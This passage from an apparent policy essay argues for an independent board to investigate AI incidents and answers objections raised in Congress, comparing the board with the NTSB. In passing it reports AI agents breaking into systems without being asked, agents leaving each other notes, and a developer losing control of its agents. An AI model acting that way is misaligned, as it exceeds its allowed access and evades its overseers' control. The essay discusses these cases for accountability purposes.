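Some lawmakers doubt that a new body is necessary. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fell short before considering new ones. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the committee that the Hugging Face incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions", because people had designed the test environments and supervised the runs. Both remarks come from Johnson (2026), *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

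Chilson is right about the human decisions, but those decisions are a reason to have a board. The NTSB's most useful findings about the door plug concerned Boeing's training and oversight. Existing laws are a poor way to find such causes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires intent, and Johnson notes that in many of these cases no human asked the agent to break in. Chilson wants the Federal Trade Commission to act against deceptive products, but its lawyers would look for a violation and could stop once they proved one.

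AI also has far fewer companies than aviation has operators. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of tens of thousands, but perhaps half a dozen American companies build the most capable models. Anyone in the industry could probably guess which company had agents leaving each other notes. Removing names would therefore protect reporters less than it does in aviation, and the law would have to shield them from punishment even if they were identified. The board could also hold reports back until it had similar ones from several companies.

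A small industry would make some of the work easier, because investigators could get to know each developer's systems well. But if California is right about how often OpenAI lost control of its agents, there would still be plenty of cases, and a board that had to investigate them all would soon fall behind. It could record every incident and fully investigate only some, as the chemical board also has to do.

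Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle in AI investigations than in most air accident investigations. A model's weights may be a company's most valuable property, and a thief could copy them. Investigators could examine the model on the developer's own computers instead of taking a copy. Explaining why staff ignored an alarm rarely requires publishing anything secret. The hardest cases would be those caused by a new training method. The board could use the restricted annex to tell other developers which behavior the method encouraged, but they might need to know something about the method itself to avoid the same mistake.

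Deliberate misuse, such as using a model to attack a hospital, would involve both the police, who need to find the attacker, and the board, which would want to know why the model's safeguards failed. The NTSB and FBI faced a similar overlap after TWA flight 800. With AI, it may take weeks to learn whether a person directed an agent. Congress could let criminal investigators lead when there is evidence that a person intended the harm, while requiring them to preserve the model and logs for the board. The board would have to keep protected interviews to itself no matter who leads, or witnesses would have little reason to trust the protection.

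Burlison also warned that the technology will "probably look entirely different" by the time a regulation that took two or three years came into effect. Similarly, if a board took a year to report, the developer might already have retired the model, and a finding about that model's particular faults would be of little use. Findings about dismissed alarms and missing reviews would stay useful for longer, since the same staff may be running tests of the next model. The board could also shorten the wait by making urgent recommendations during the inquiry.

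When AI developers find a fault in a model that customers use through the internet, they can change it for everyone at once, whereas airlines needed years to refit thousands of fuel tanks. Developers cannot recall copies of open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. A board would have to address its recommendations to the people using those copies, and it might not know who they were.

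The last objection is that security agencies could do the work. Warner's bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. One of its sponsors, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. But if a model the NSA had approved later caused an accident, the agency would have to examine its own review as part of the investigation. An independent board would need people with clearances, and it could include cleared experts from outside the government, as the advisory board in Warner's bill would.

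The ROOT CAUSE Act's plan to put the board inside CISA has a similar weakness, because CISA gives federal agencies cybersecurity orders and advice that may turn out to be wrong. It could still be a practical way to start. DFRLab thought the Cyber Safety Review Board had benefited from being in the Department of Homeland Security and should stay there in the near term, while lawmakers considered when to make it independent. Herr (2024) testified in writing that the United States created its first body for investigating civil air accidents in the 1920s and did not arrive at the current one until the 1970s, after significant battles over its membership, size and independence.
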